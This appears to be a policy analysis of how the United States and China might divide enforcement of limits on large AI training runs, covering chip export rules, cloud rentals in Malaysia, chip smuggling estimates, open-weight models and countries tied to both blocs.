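The data centre operator is the obvious party to hold responsible, since it can cut a customer off. But an operator in Seattle may refuse to act, or may not know what is running in a foreign subsidiary, while the government that hosts the data centre can cut the electricity. A rule based on the customer would focus on the party that intends to train the model, but it would require the operator to find out who the customer really is.

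American law has recently put much more weight on who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had long restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, so the example company from Singapore would count as Chinese.

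Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single system count together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer across several sites. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips arrive, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale.

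Providers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

The American threshold is high by the standards of Scher and colleagues. A customer with 750 H100s, just under the limit, could in about a month exceed 10^24 operations, the level above which they would ban training. A French or Brazilian company could also rent ten times as much computing power without triggering the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to keep foreign data centres from undermining existing restrictions on American technology. To enforce limits on dangerous training, officials would have to check what a customer was computing as well as where its parent company was.

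US enforcers would have some of what they need, because data centres must now investigate their customers, including indirect owners. This is the hardest part of identifying who is behind a training run. Enforcers would have less to build on for customers outside the embargoed countries. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report large training runs. In June 2026 two members of Congress were still seeking the much weaker Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

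China treats clouds differently. Its draft controls depend mainly on whether the technology crosses the border, and little on who the customer is. A Chinese company exports a restricted model if it installs it on a foreign client's machines, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, but not if it keeps the model on its own machines and lets foreigners use it over the internet. Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad would get near-automatic approval. So if a division made China responsible for Chinese companies wherever they rent or own computing power, most of its new duty would fall where Chinese law is currently loosest.

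A division by customer would also conflict with the new American rule, under which Washington polices Chinese customers in third countries, because it would give that job to Beijing. Either the United States would have to suspend part of the rule, or China would have to accept that American officials would keep licensing its companies' computing power for their own reasons.

### Chips

American power over chips comes largely from the foreign direct product rule. Export law ordinarily covers goods leaving the country that wrote it, but under this rule the United States also claims authority over goods made entirely abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip qualifies, because engineers design it with American software and factories make it partly with American machines. TSMC can therefore need a US licence to send a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia.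 In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's biggest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying it within months.

The version for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule doesn't change this. The bureau also has chip factories do some of the policing. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or the designer's parent, is in a restricted country. By contrast, China's draft controls would make it easy for Chinese companies to have their designs made in foreign factories.

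Since November exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an American company owns the buyer and the exporter reports the sale. The bureau names these countries as places from which chips are likely to be diverted. It published the rule on 15 November, the same day that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, so joining the American bloc evidently does not stop the United States from treating a country as a risk.

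Some chokepoints in the chip supply chain lie outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other equipment that chip factories would struggle to replace. US officials spent years persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales to China, and both introduced new controls in 2023. When the United States extended its own rule to more foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others. This let both governments keep policing their own companies, but they knew the United States could end the exemption if they stopped.

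China also has leverage. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make without TSMC, though in smaller numbers and with older equipment, and China could track or withhold these chips most easily. China also refines nearly all of the world's gallium and about nine-tenths of its rare earths, which go into chipmaking equipment and many other machines. In October 2025 Beijing announced its own version of the American rule, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship goods containing as little as 0.1% by value of certain Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. A month later it suspended the measure for a year as part of a trade truce. Withholding minerals is a poor way to stop a particular project, because a shortage hurts every buyer and takes months to affect a data centre. It would be mainly useful against the other power, or against a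 whole country.

Dividing chips by location works better for stopping a training run, because someone has to go to the building where the chips are. The designer and manufacturer matter more for recording who bought which chips. Assigning responsibility by manufacturer would also be politically difficult, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not readily sign a text that put TSMC's factories in an American sphere. A rule based on the designer would cover most of the same chips without mentioning Taiwan.

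### Unequal spheres

However the two governments draw the line, the American sphere will contain far more hardware. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed about 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. By their own estimate, the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it dates from March 2025, so the exact shares may well have changed, but only a large error would change the general picture. Many of the remaining systems are in Europe and Japan, which would add to the American side. Counting by chip designer would widen the gap, because many of the chips in China are Nvidia's.

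The two sides are more evenly matched in developers, at roughly six to five, than in computing power, at five to one. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and adds Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other American companies at the frontier. Its Chinese examples are DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the companies in the Reuters report, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, would bring the Chinese total to five. These are lists of examples, and there is no agreed definition of where the frontier begins.

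The two powers would therefore have different jobs. The United States would have more data centres to watch, more cloud customers to identify and more allies to manage. China would have fewer chips to count, but its companies give away models that people everywhere can run, so the models that leave its sphere may matter more than what happens inside it. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

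Equal effort is also hard to define. If the United States failed to watch 1% of the computing power within its borders, it would miss 0.75% of the total in the list. China would have to overlook 5% of its own to miss as much. American officials could then fairly claim to be five times as thorough, even though both countries had left the same amount of hardware unwatched. The United States would therefore benefit from a standard based on the percentage each country misses, and China from one based on the absolute amount.

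China would therefore depend more on the other side's good faith, because most of the machines that could train a dangerous model would be in a sphere that its officials could not enter. Relative to its gain, China would lose more from a faithless partner, so its trust threshold for joining would be higher. The United States can also deny chips to projects in China's sphere, while China has little comparable power over projects in the American one. The United States would thus give up more by promising not to interfere, and China would have good reason to doubt that the United States would keep that promise in a crisis.

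### A single case, from detection to shutdown

The simplest case is one that every rule assigns to the same power. Suppose a South Korean company, with Korean owners and staff, buys 2,000 AI chips that a Korean firm designed and made. Each chip is about as fast as an H100. The company installs them in its own building near Busan and starts to train a model. South Korea is an American ally and a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so under divided enforcement the United States would handle the case.

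Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, the run would cross the threshold for requiring approval in less than three hours and, like the warehouse run, would reach the ban threshold after about twelve days.

Someone first has to notice the run. Electricity use might not reveal it, because 2,000 such chips and their cooling draw around three megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory. The chip company's sales records are more promising, since they show who bought 2,000 of its fastest chips and where it delivered them. An employee might also disclose the run. If American intelligence learns of it before Seoul does, it can share the evidence with fewer worries than it would have with Beijing, because the United States and South Korea have exchanged secrets for decades.

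South Korean officials then need a legal basis to act. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the proposed ban begins. The act does not forbid such training, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. As the law stands, the company near Busan would be doing nothing illegal. South Korea would need to have already passed a ban, as the draft treaty requires of every member.

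With such a law in place, the remaining steps could take only a day. Prosecutors get a warrant, police enter the building, and technicians stop the run and save its logs. They also remove every copy of the half-trained model so that the company can't resume training elsewhere. Officials seal the chips or take them away. Seoul reports to Washington, and Washington tells Beijing that the case is closed.

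Now suppose Seoul is reluctant, perhaps because the company is a national champion and the government thinks the limits are too strict. Washington could put the company on its Entity List, which would cut it off from controlled American technology, and could threaten the Korean chip maker with the same. This would hurt both companies, which depend on American software and equipment, but it would mainly affect the next batch of chips. The 2,000 already in the building would keep working. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A similar threat here would take weeks to agree in Washington and longer to have any effect. Financial sanctions on the managers are probably the fastest tool, since few people in international business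 can do without dollars.

The United States cannot compel South Korea to carry out the entry, the seizure or the arrests. American police have no authority in Busan, and a threat to withdraw American troops from Korea over one company's training run would be too large to be believed. The United States would have to bargain for South Korea's cooperation before a case arose, because twelve days is not long enough to negotiate a criminal law. South Korea might ask for guaranteed supplies of chips, access to the best American models, or a say in setting the limits. It would very likely want an assurance that American developers faced the same limits.

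That bargain became harder in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models and made no exception for allies. The European Union responded by stressing its digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, and a former Commerce Department official, Saif Khan, expected much of the world to lean a little more towards Chinese open-weight models. An Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners. MacCarthy calls Washington's ability to cut off access a kill switch, and doubts that other countries will give up Chinese models when they could lose American ones overnight.

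China would face its own version of this case if the building were in Pakistan, a signatory of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and filled with Huawei chips. Beijing has less practice than Washington at making foreign companies obey its export law. But its new register requires exporters of the listed technologies to name the foreign recipient and the intended use, which could show officials where to look. Beijing could also withdraw the easier technology exports that its commerce ministry has promised for cooperation among the organization's members. How much that would matter depends on what else Pakistan could buy. The November rule restored licence requirements on advanced American chips for a long list of countries, including Pakistan. By making these countries more dependent on Huawei, the United States has also given China more power to shut down their projects.

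## Gaps where the two blocs meet

The training run near Busan was easy to assign because its owners, staff, chips and building were all in one American ally. Many companies spread these across several countries, usually for ordinary commercial reasons, and a developer that wanted to avoid both powers would do the same.

Dividing enforcement between the US and China can leave some projects less well policed than they would be without a division. If both powers were free to act anywhere, one might still stop a project that the other missed or ignored. Under a division, each has promised to stay out of the other's sphere, so neither can make up for the other's failures there. This creates boundary gaps, which are projects or flows that neither power clearly has the duty or the means to police.

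Sometimes both powers disclaim a case, each citing the fact that places it in the other's sphere. Sometimes both claim it and interfere with each other's enforcement. And sometimes everyone agrees which power is responsible, but that power cannot see what is happening because the evidence is in the other's sphere. Better drafting can do a lot about disclaimed and disputed cases, but very little for a government that lacks the evidence.

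### A rented data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen sets up a subsidiary, which rents 2,000 Nvidia H100s in a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia. A Singapore company operates the data centre. Engineers in Shenzhen log in and start a training run that will pass Scher and colleagues' ban threshold after about twelve days.

| Rule | Deciding fact | Responsible power | Its quickest move |
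|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Parent company in Shenzhen | China | Order the parent to stop the run |
| Chip | Nvidia's design | United States | Block further chips, which leaves the 2,000 running |
| Site | Johor | Unclear, as Malaysia has close ties to both | Ask Malaysia to cut the power |
| Operator | Singapore company | United States | Press the operator to cut off its customer |

Beijing could decline the case on the grounds that the machines are American, sit outside China and belong to someone else. Washington could reply that the company and the engineers are Chinese. Both could be acting in good faith, but each would prefer to leave the case to the other, because intervening would mean a quarrel with Malaysia and perhaps a claim for compensation.

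If the half-trained model looked valuable, both governments might claim the case. American officials might want the operator to seize the machines and preserve the logs, while Chinese officials might tell the parent company to delete everything or move it to China. If the operator followed either government's instructions, it could break the other's law.

Suppose instead that the agreement clearly gave the case to China as the owner's government. Chinese officials could question the engineers, but the records of what the chips were doing would be held in Johor and Singapore by a company with good reasons not to give Beijing a customer's data. If the agreement gave the case to the United States, its officials could trace the chips' sale but might not learn who was renting them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot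 know how Chinese companies use computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

The United States already claims jurisdiction over much of this area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company itself is. The November rule on remote access extended this approach from buying chips to renting them. The rule sets no minimum for American content, as Morrison Foerster point out, so a data centre cannot avoid it by using foreign-made servers that contain controlled American chips.

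The other governments involved gave way quickly. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

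A real case in the same month resembled the invented one. The United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and several of its affiliates to its Entity List. One affiliate, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from DayOne, a data centre company also based in Singapore. Within days DayOne told its lenders that it would end the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. If 2,000 H100s and their cooling need three megawatts, 18 megawatts would support about 12,000 H100s, enough to pass the ban threshold in two days.

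In practice, the United States can get its way in Malaysia because it controls the chips, at least with a landlord like DayOne, which hopes to list its shares in New York. But it acted only after the trouble over Megaspeed had been building for a year or more, and ending a lease is much slower than stopping a training run. Its success also depended on Beijing staying out of the matter. If the two countries had divided cases by owner, American officials would have promised to leave a Chinese customer to Beijing.

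### Choosing a tie-breaker

The two governments could agree in advance on which fact determines who enforces the rules at a site. Giving priority to the site's location would be simplest, because a building has one address and local police can reach it quickly. In Johor, this rule would work only once the governments had also agreed on whose sphere Malaysia was in. The rule would also draw developers to whichever host country was least interested in inspecting them.

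An owner-first rule gives the case to the government that can put pressure on the people who want the run, but those people can be hard to identify. When the Washington non-profit C4ADS (2026) studied trade and company records for Megaspeed, it found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Trained investigators with plenty of time could establish no more than that. Two governments with twelve days would be unlikely to do much better, and each could interpret the evidence to suit itself.

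A company's place of registration is an even worse basis for deciding which bloc is responsible, because it can be changed with paperwork alone. In 2025 a Chinese developer was renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the data centre asked the developer to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports (Fortune, 2025), so its officials were learning about the project from a newspaper.

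A rule based on the chip's designer would hand the United States so many cases inside China that Beijing would not sign it.

The agreement could also ignore nationality and give each case to whichever power can stop the run soonest. In the Johor case this might be China, since one call to Shenzhen could end the run. The rule makes sense for emergencies, but the governments would have to decide during the emergency which of them could act faster, and a power that wanted the case for other reasons would claim that it could.

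A fixed ranking with a deadline looks more workable. The text might rank the site first, then the operator, then the owner, and skip any fact that did not clearly point to one sphere. The first fact that did would determine which power received the case, and that power would have two days to confirm that it had taken it. If it did not, the case would pass to the other power. Only one power would hold a case at a time, and neither could end a case by staying silent. In Johor the site is unclear, so the case would go first to the United States, based on the operator. A power could still accept a case promptly and then do nothing, which no tie-breaker can prevent.

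Or the governments could try to reduce the number of such cases by requiring large customers to rent machines only within their owner's sphere. The developer, the operator and the machines would then normally fall under the same power. The American rule already pushes Chinese companies in that direction. Beijing would give up a lot, because most of the best chips are outside its sphere, and it would probably want a supply of chips in return.

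### What already gets across

American chip controls offer the best evidence on how much gets through a border that a government is trying hard to police. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

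Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first used public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method used press reports on how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many chips each one sells, and gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the first.

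The least certain number is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80%, based partly on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. That estimate is weaker support for Epoch AI's than it appears, because Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS one.

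Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the allegations. In one, US prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of all the diverted chips ended up there. The other involves Megaspeed, which Bloomberg reported had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000, and Epoch AI allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. The evidence is stronger in a much smaller case, where a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

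In November Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The report does not establish that these were the missing chips.

Epoch AI notes that Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips within China. The American government treats the trade as a serious crime, but dealers inside China can advertise. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how much smuggling would occur under an agreement that both powers supported, since Beijing has had no reason to stop a flow that benefits Chinese companies. If China banned unregistered chips, smuggling might fall substantially. But the dealers would still have their skills and contacts, and could sell to buyers in other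 countries.

Trade statistics can also contain discrepancies that neither side would notice from its own figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and the server category includes many ordinary machines. Still, a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone. Two powers that police their own sides separately may never compare their figures and find such a gap.

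Renting chips is simpler than smuggling them. Epoch AI left renting out of its estimate because it was mostly legal until November. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the think tank CSIS, cites projections that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of that. American companies have been building there too. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes giants from both countries investing billions in the same small market.

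Some newer deals involve even more countries. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Under one lease, China's Tencent would use 6,000 GB300 chips from the American company Nvidia at a site in Indonesia. By the conversion CSIS uses, those chips equal about 23,000 H100s, roughly thirty times the American licensing threshold.

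The November rule may shrink this business, but it could also move it elsewhere. Three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule appeared (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly looked at data centres in Europe, mainly for running models but also for training them (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

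*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were commercially available to rent. Two analysts at ChinaTalk, one counting chips and the other counting workloads, separately estimated that Chinese companies use a total of 2.7 and 2.8 million, including foreign clouds. The second analyst warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Even a perfect total would not help much with enforcement, because the 2,000 chips in Johor are less than 0.1% of it, and a training run of that size can't be found by looking at national figures.

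### Models that cross by download

Open-weight models pose a different problem because they can spread from one bloc to the other without a physical shipment. Once a developer in Beijing publishes a model, someone in Chicago can be running it the same day. The developer's government is clearly responsible, since it could have stopped the release, but the other power also has to deal with the consequences.

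Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, contrasts computing power, which is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which are much harder to control. She notes that AI abilities spread especially fast when developers publish a model's weights. A division into spheres relies on officials being able to reach what they regulate, but published weights spread beyond their reach.

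The receiving power has a few partial remedies. Washington could bar American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous Chinese model, which would inconvenience large users and make the model harder to run at scale. The ban would not stop people who had already downloaded the model, and they would probably include the users Washington was most worried about. Only prevention at the source really works, which means testing a model before release and withholding it if it fails.

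How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. On 3 December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity, where the danger is more immediate, at six to seven months. These figures compare public products, and the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

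If American officials find that a new closed model is dangerous, they may have only a few months before an open one can do the same things. They could use that time to repair software or warn hospitals, but not to stop the open model, because under a division that decision would belong to Beijing. Chinese officials would depend on Washington in the same way for American open models, but the leading open models are Chinese, so most of the dependence is currently on the American side.

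Neither government has designed its export law to address this problem. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. CSIS warned that this could encourage countries facing limits on chips to turn to open models. The United States never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The exemption was reasonable because open models are useful to researchers and small companies, and the freedom to publish them also protects a lot of harmless work. An agreement would have to restrict open models only when they have particular dangerous abilities, and each power would have to trust the other's tests.

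### Polluted rivers and a bank with two homes

*Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman 2005) uses American rivers to measure what happens when separate authorities police something that flows across their borders. The Clean Water Act lets the federal government hand permitting and enforcement to individual states, and states took this on at different times. Sigman could therefore compare water quality at the same monitoring stations before and after an upstream state took control, which removes the effect of permanent differences between locations. Water quality was about 4% worse downstream of states that had taken control, at a cost of some $17 million a year.

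This is fairly close to the choice between joint and divided enforcement, because only the enforcer changed and the law stayed the same. The effect was real but modest. It also arose among states that shared a federal government and courts where a downstream neighbour could complain, whereas the United States and China share neither.

Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used a natural experiment in Brazil, where counties kept splitting into smaller ones, so a stretch of river in the middle of a county could later be at the edge of one. They combined maps of the changing borders with about 9,000 measurements from 321 monitoring stations. Pollution rose by about 2.3% for every kilometre closer a river came to the point where it left a county. Local governments apparently allowed more pollution where it would mostly affect people in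 the next county downstream.

Lipscomb and Mobarak also found that the overall effect of splitting counties on pollution was close to zero. New counties brought larger local budgets, which seem to have paid for enough cleanup to offset the damage near the borders. Dividing AI enforcement might have a similar benefit if the two powers, each feeling responsible for its own sphere, put more people and money into the work than a joint body would. But excellent policing elsewhere would not make up for a catastrophic model trained near the boundary, because a single disaster does not average out as pollution does.

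The comparison with river pollution also depends on where the harm falls. A factory at the county line sends nearly all of its waste downstream into the next county. But an AI system that its makers could not control would endanger both powers, so neither could safely ignore one in its own sphere. The comparison fits better for a model that is mainly useful for attacking foreign banks or power grids, because most of the damage would fall on the other side.

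The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows what can happen when a company splits itself among several supervisors. BCCI's holding company and one of its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg, the other main bank was registered in the Cayman Islands, and the managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was formally responsible for the group, but the group did almost all of its business elsewhere, and the supervisor lacked both the staff and the access to examine it. The Bank of England had more staff and better access but did not want responsibility for the whole group. For years the two main banks also had different auditors, so no outsider saw the complete accounts.

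BCCI was thus both a disclaimed case and one that the responsible supervisor could not see. In 1987 supervisors from several countries began to meet as a group, known as a college, to compare what they knew. The fraud continued until July 1991, when they closed the bank together after its auditor reported the scale of the false accounting to the Bank of England. Creditors faced losses of billions of dollars.

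In the reforms that followed, the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, said in 1992 that a single home authority should supervise all of an international bank's operations. Other countries could restrict a bank whose home authority was inadequate. The European Union later required a bank to keep its head office in the country where it was registered, which made it harder for a bank to be based in two countries. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to name one responsible power before renting a large cluster, and would let the host country refuse the rental if that power did not accept the role.

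### What joint enforcement would also miss

A defender of the division could fairly reply that joint enforcement has gaps too. A mixed team of inspectors cannot visit a warehouse that nobody has noticed, and Malaysia could refuse entry to a joint team as easily as to Chinese or American officials alone. A joint body also could not recall a published model. BCCI's supervisors were in regular contact for about four years while the bank kept losing money.

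Joint enforcement can also create a gap that a division avoids. Under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, China could stall action in Johor until the run had finished. If a division had clearly assigned the case to the United States, American officials could have pressed the operator on the first day.

Some failures come from the division itself. Under a joint body, the same officials would handle the Johor case whether or not the developer was Chinese or the chips American. They could also compare the engineers' messages from Shenzhen with the operator's logs from Singapore, or one country's customs figures with another's. Divided enforcement leaves those records with two governments that have agreed not to look into each other's affairs. It also creates the weaker interest in harm on the other side of the line that Sigman and the Brazilian study measured.

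The disputes over who is responsible are probably the easiest of these gaps to fix, since a ranking and a deadline would settle most of them without inspectors entering the other bloc's territory. The separated records are harder to fix. Each power would have to tell the other which customers, chips and companies it was worried about, and avoiding such disclosures was much of the appeal of a division.

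## States that belong to both blocs or to neither

In the Johor case, the data centre's location did not settle which power was responsible, because Malaysia has close ties to both. Many countries are in a similar position, and some have enough money, minerals or electricity to host very large training runs. If the United States and China divided enforcement, they would have to agree on who polices these swing states, and each could ask for something in return.

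### Membership lists and other ties

Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026, and three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, found no other country in both as of 22 October. Pax Silica had 27 signatories by November, and Kazakhstan is the only one among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC names, although China now counts 38 members.

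Kazakhstan depends on both American and Chinese technology. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. An American developer, Firebird, has agreed to help build a site for 100,000 AI chips at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, at a planned cost of $10 billion. The minister hopes to commission 186 megawatts in 2027, enough to power about 124,000 H100s, which could reach Scher and colleagues' ban threshold in under five hours. The country's main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published, and RUSI reports that Chinese companies supply parts of several other layers of its AI stack.

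Several other countries have joined only one club, or neither, but have important ties elsewhere.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | American chips, Chinese equipment |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | US trade agreement, October 2025 |
| Cambodia | No | Yes | US trade agreement, October 2025 |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | US trade agreement, February 2026 |
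| Brazil | No | Yes | The US is its largest trading partner after China |
| India | Yes | No | In the BRICS group with China |
| UAE | Yes | No | In the BRICS group with China |
| Qatar | Yes | No | Long-term gas contracts with Chinese companies |
| Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Türkiye | No | No | Substantial trade with both powers |

Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, explains the trade agreements as hedging. Most South-East Asian governments wanted American investment and market access, and a bilateral deal gave them much of that without a public show of alignment. The Malaysian agreement, as signed, also calls for Malaysia to match some of the trade restrictions Washington imposes for economic or national security reasons. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so Malaysia, a member of the Chinese-led body, has in this respect promised the United States more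 than Pax Silica's signatories did by joining.

Singapore is in Pax Silica, but in a 2026 survey by the Singapore institute ISEAS, 66.3% of respondents there said they would pick China if forced to choose, up from 47.1% a year earlier. Simanjuntak thinks the government signed because it was an easy way to stay on good terms with both powers. Membership is also a poor guide to where chips end up. Of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security named in November as likely places for diversion, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are in WAICO, Singapore is in Pax Silica and Thailand is in neither.

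Canada and Mexico, two of America's closest economic partners, are not members of its Pax Silica initiative. Canada takes part only as an observer. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out both countries, though he still thinks well of the initiative. Nobody would seriously propose putting either country in the Chinese sphere, so the two powers would need some basis other than membership for assigning countries to spheres.

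India signed the Pax Silica declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. At the ceremony, the American representative, Gor, said "free nations" would develop and control technologies together with India, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. Four months later the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models without warning, and India asked for an assurance that this would not happen again. India is very unlikely to accept Chinese enforcement because the two countries have a disputed border. But it may not accept American decisions about its data centres either, since it already wants protection from American decisions about models.

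In the Turkish newspaper column *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that states are managing their dependence on others at each layer of the technology, from minerals to legal norms, and will not pick a side. This fits Kazakhstan well. It also makes it harder to divide enforcement by country, because a state can depend on one power for chips and on the other for models, and each power would then have leverage over only part of a project.

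### The letter telling countries to choose

In August 2026 Washington seemed likely to try to end these overlaps. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both camps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, notes that the draft does not name China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote. Kazakhstan's second signature had prompted the letter.

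The drafters were asking for more than the 35 governments had promised. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the governments express their "desire" for an approach that favours growth and say that they plan, intend or aim to cooperate. They do not promise to stay out of other organizations. They even say they will work together on trusted open models, a field in which Chinese companies currently lead.

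Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether its wording would change first, and the State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that Washington had sent it. Officials may have made the point in private. Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe, mentions reports that Kazakhstan has been asked to decide, and Haidar's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) describes growing pressure to choose.

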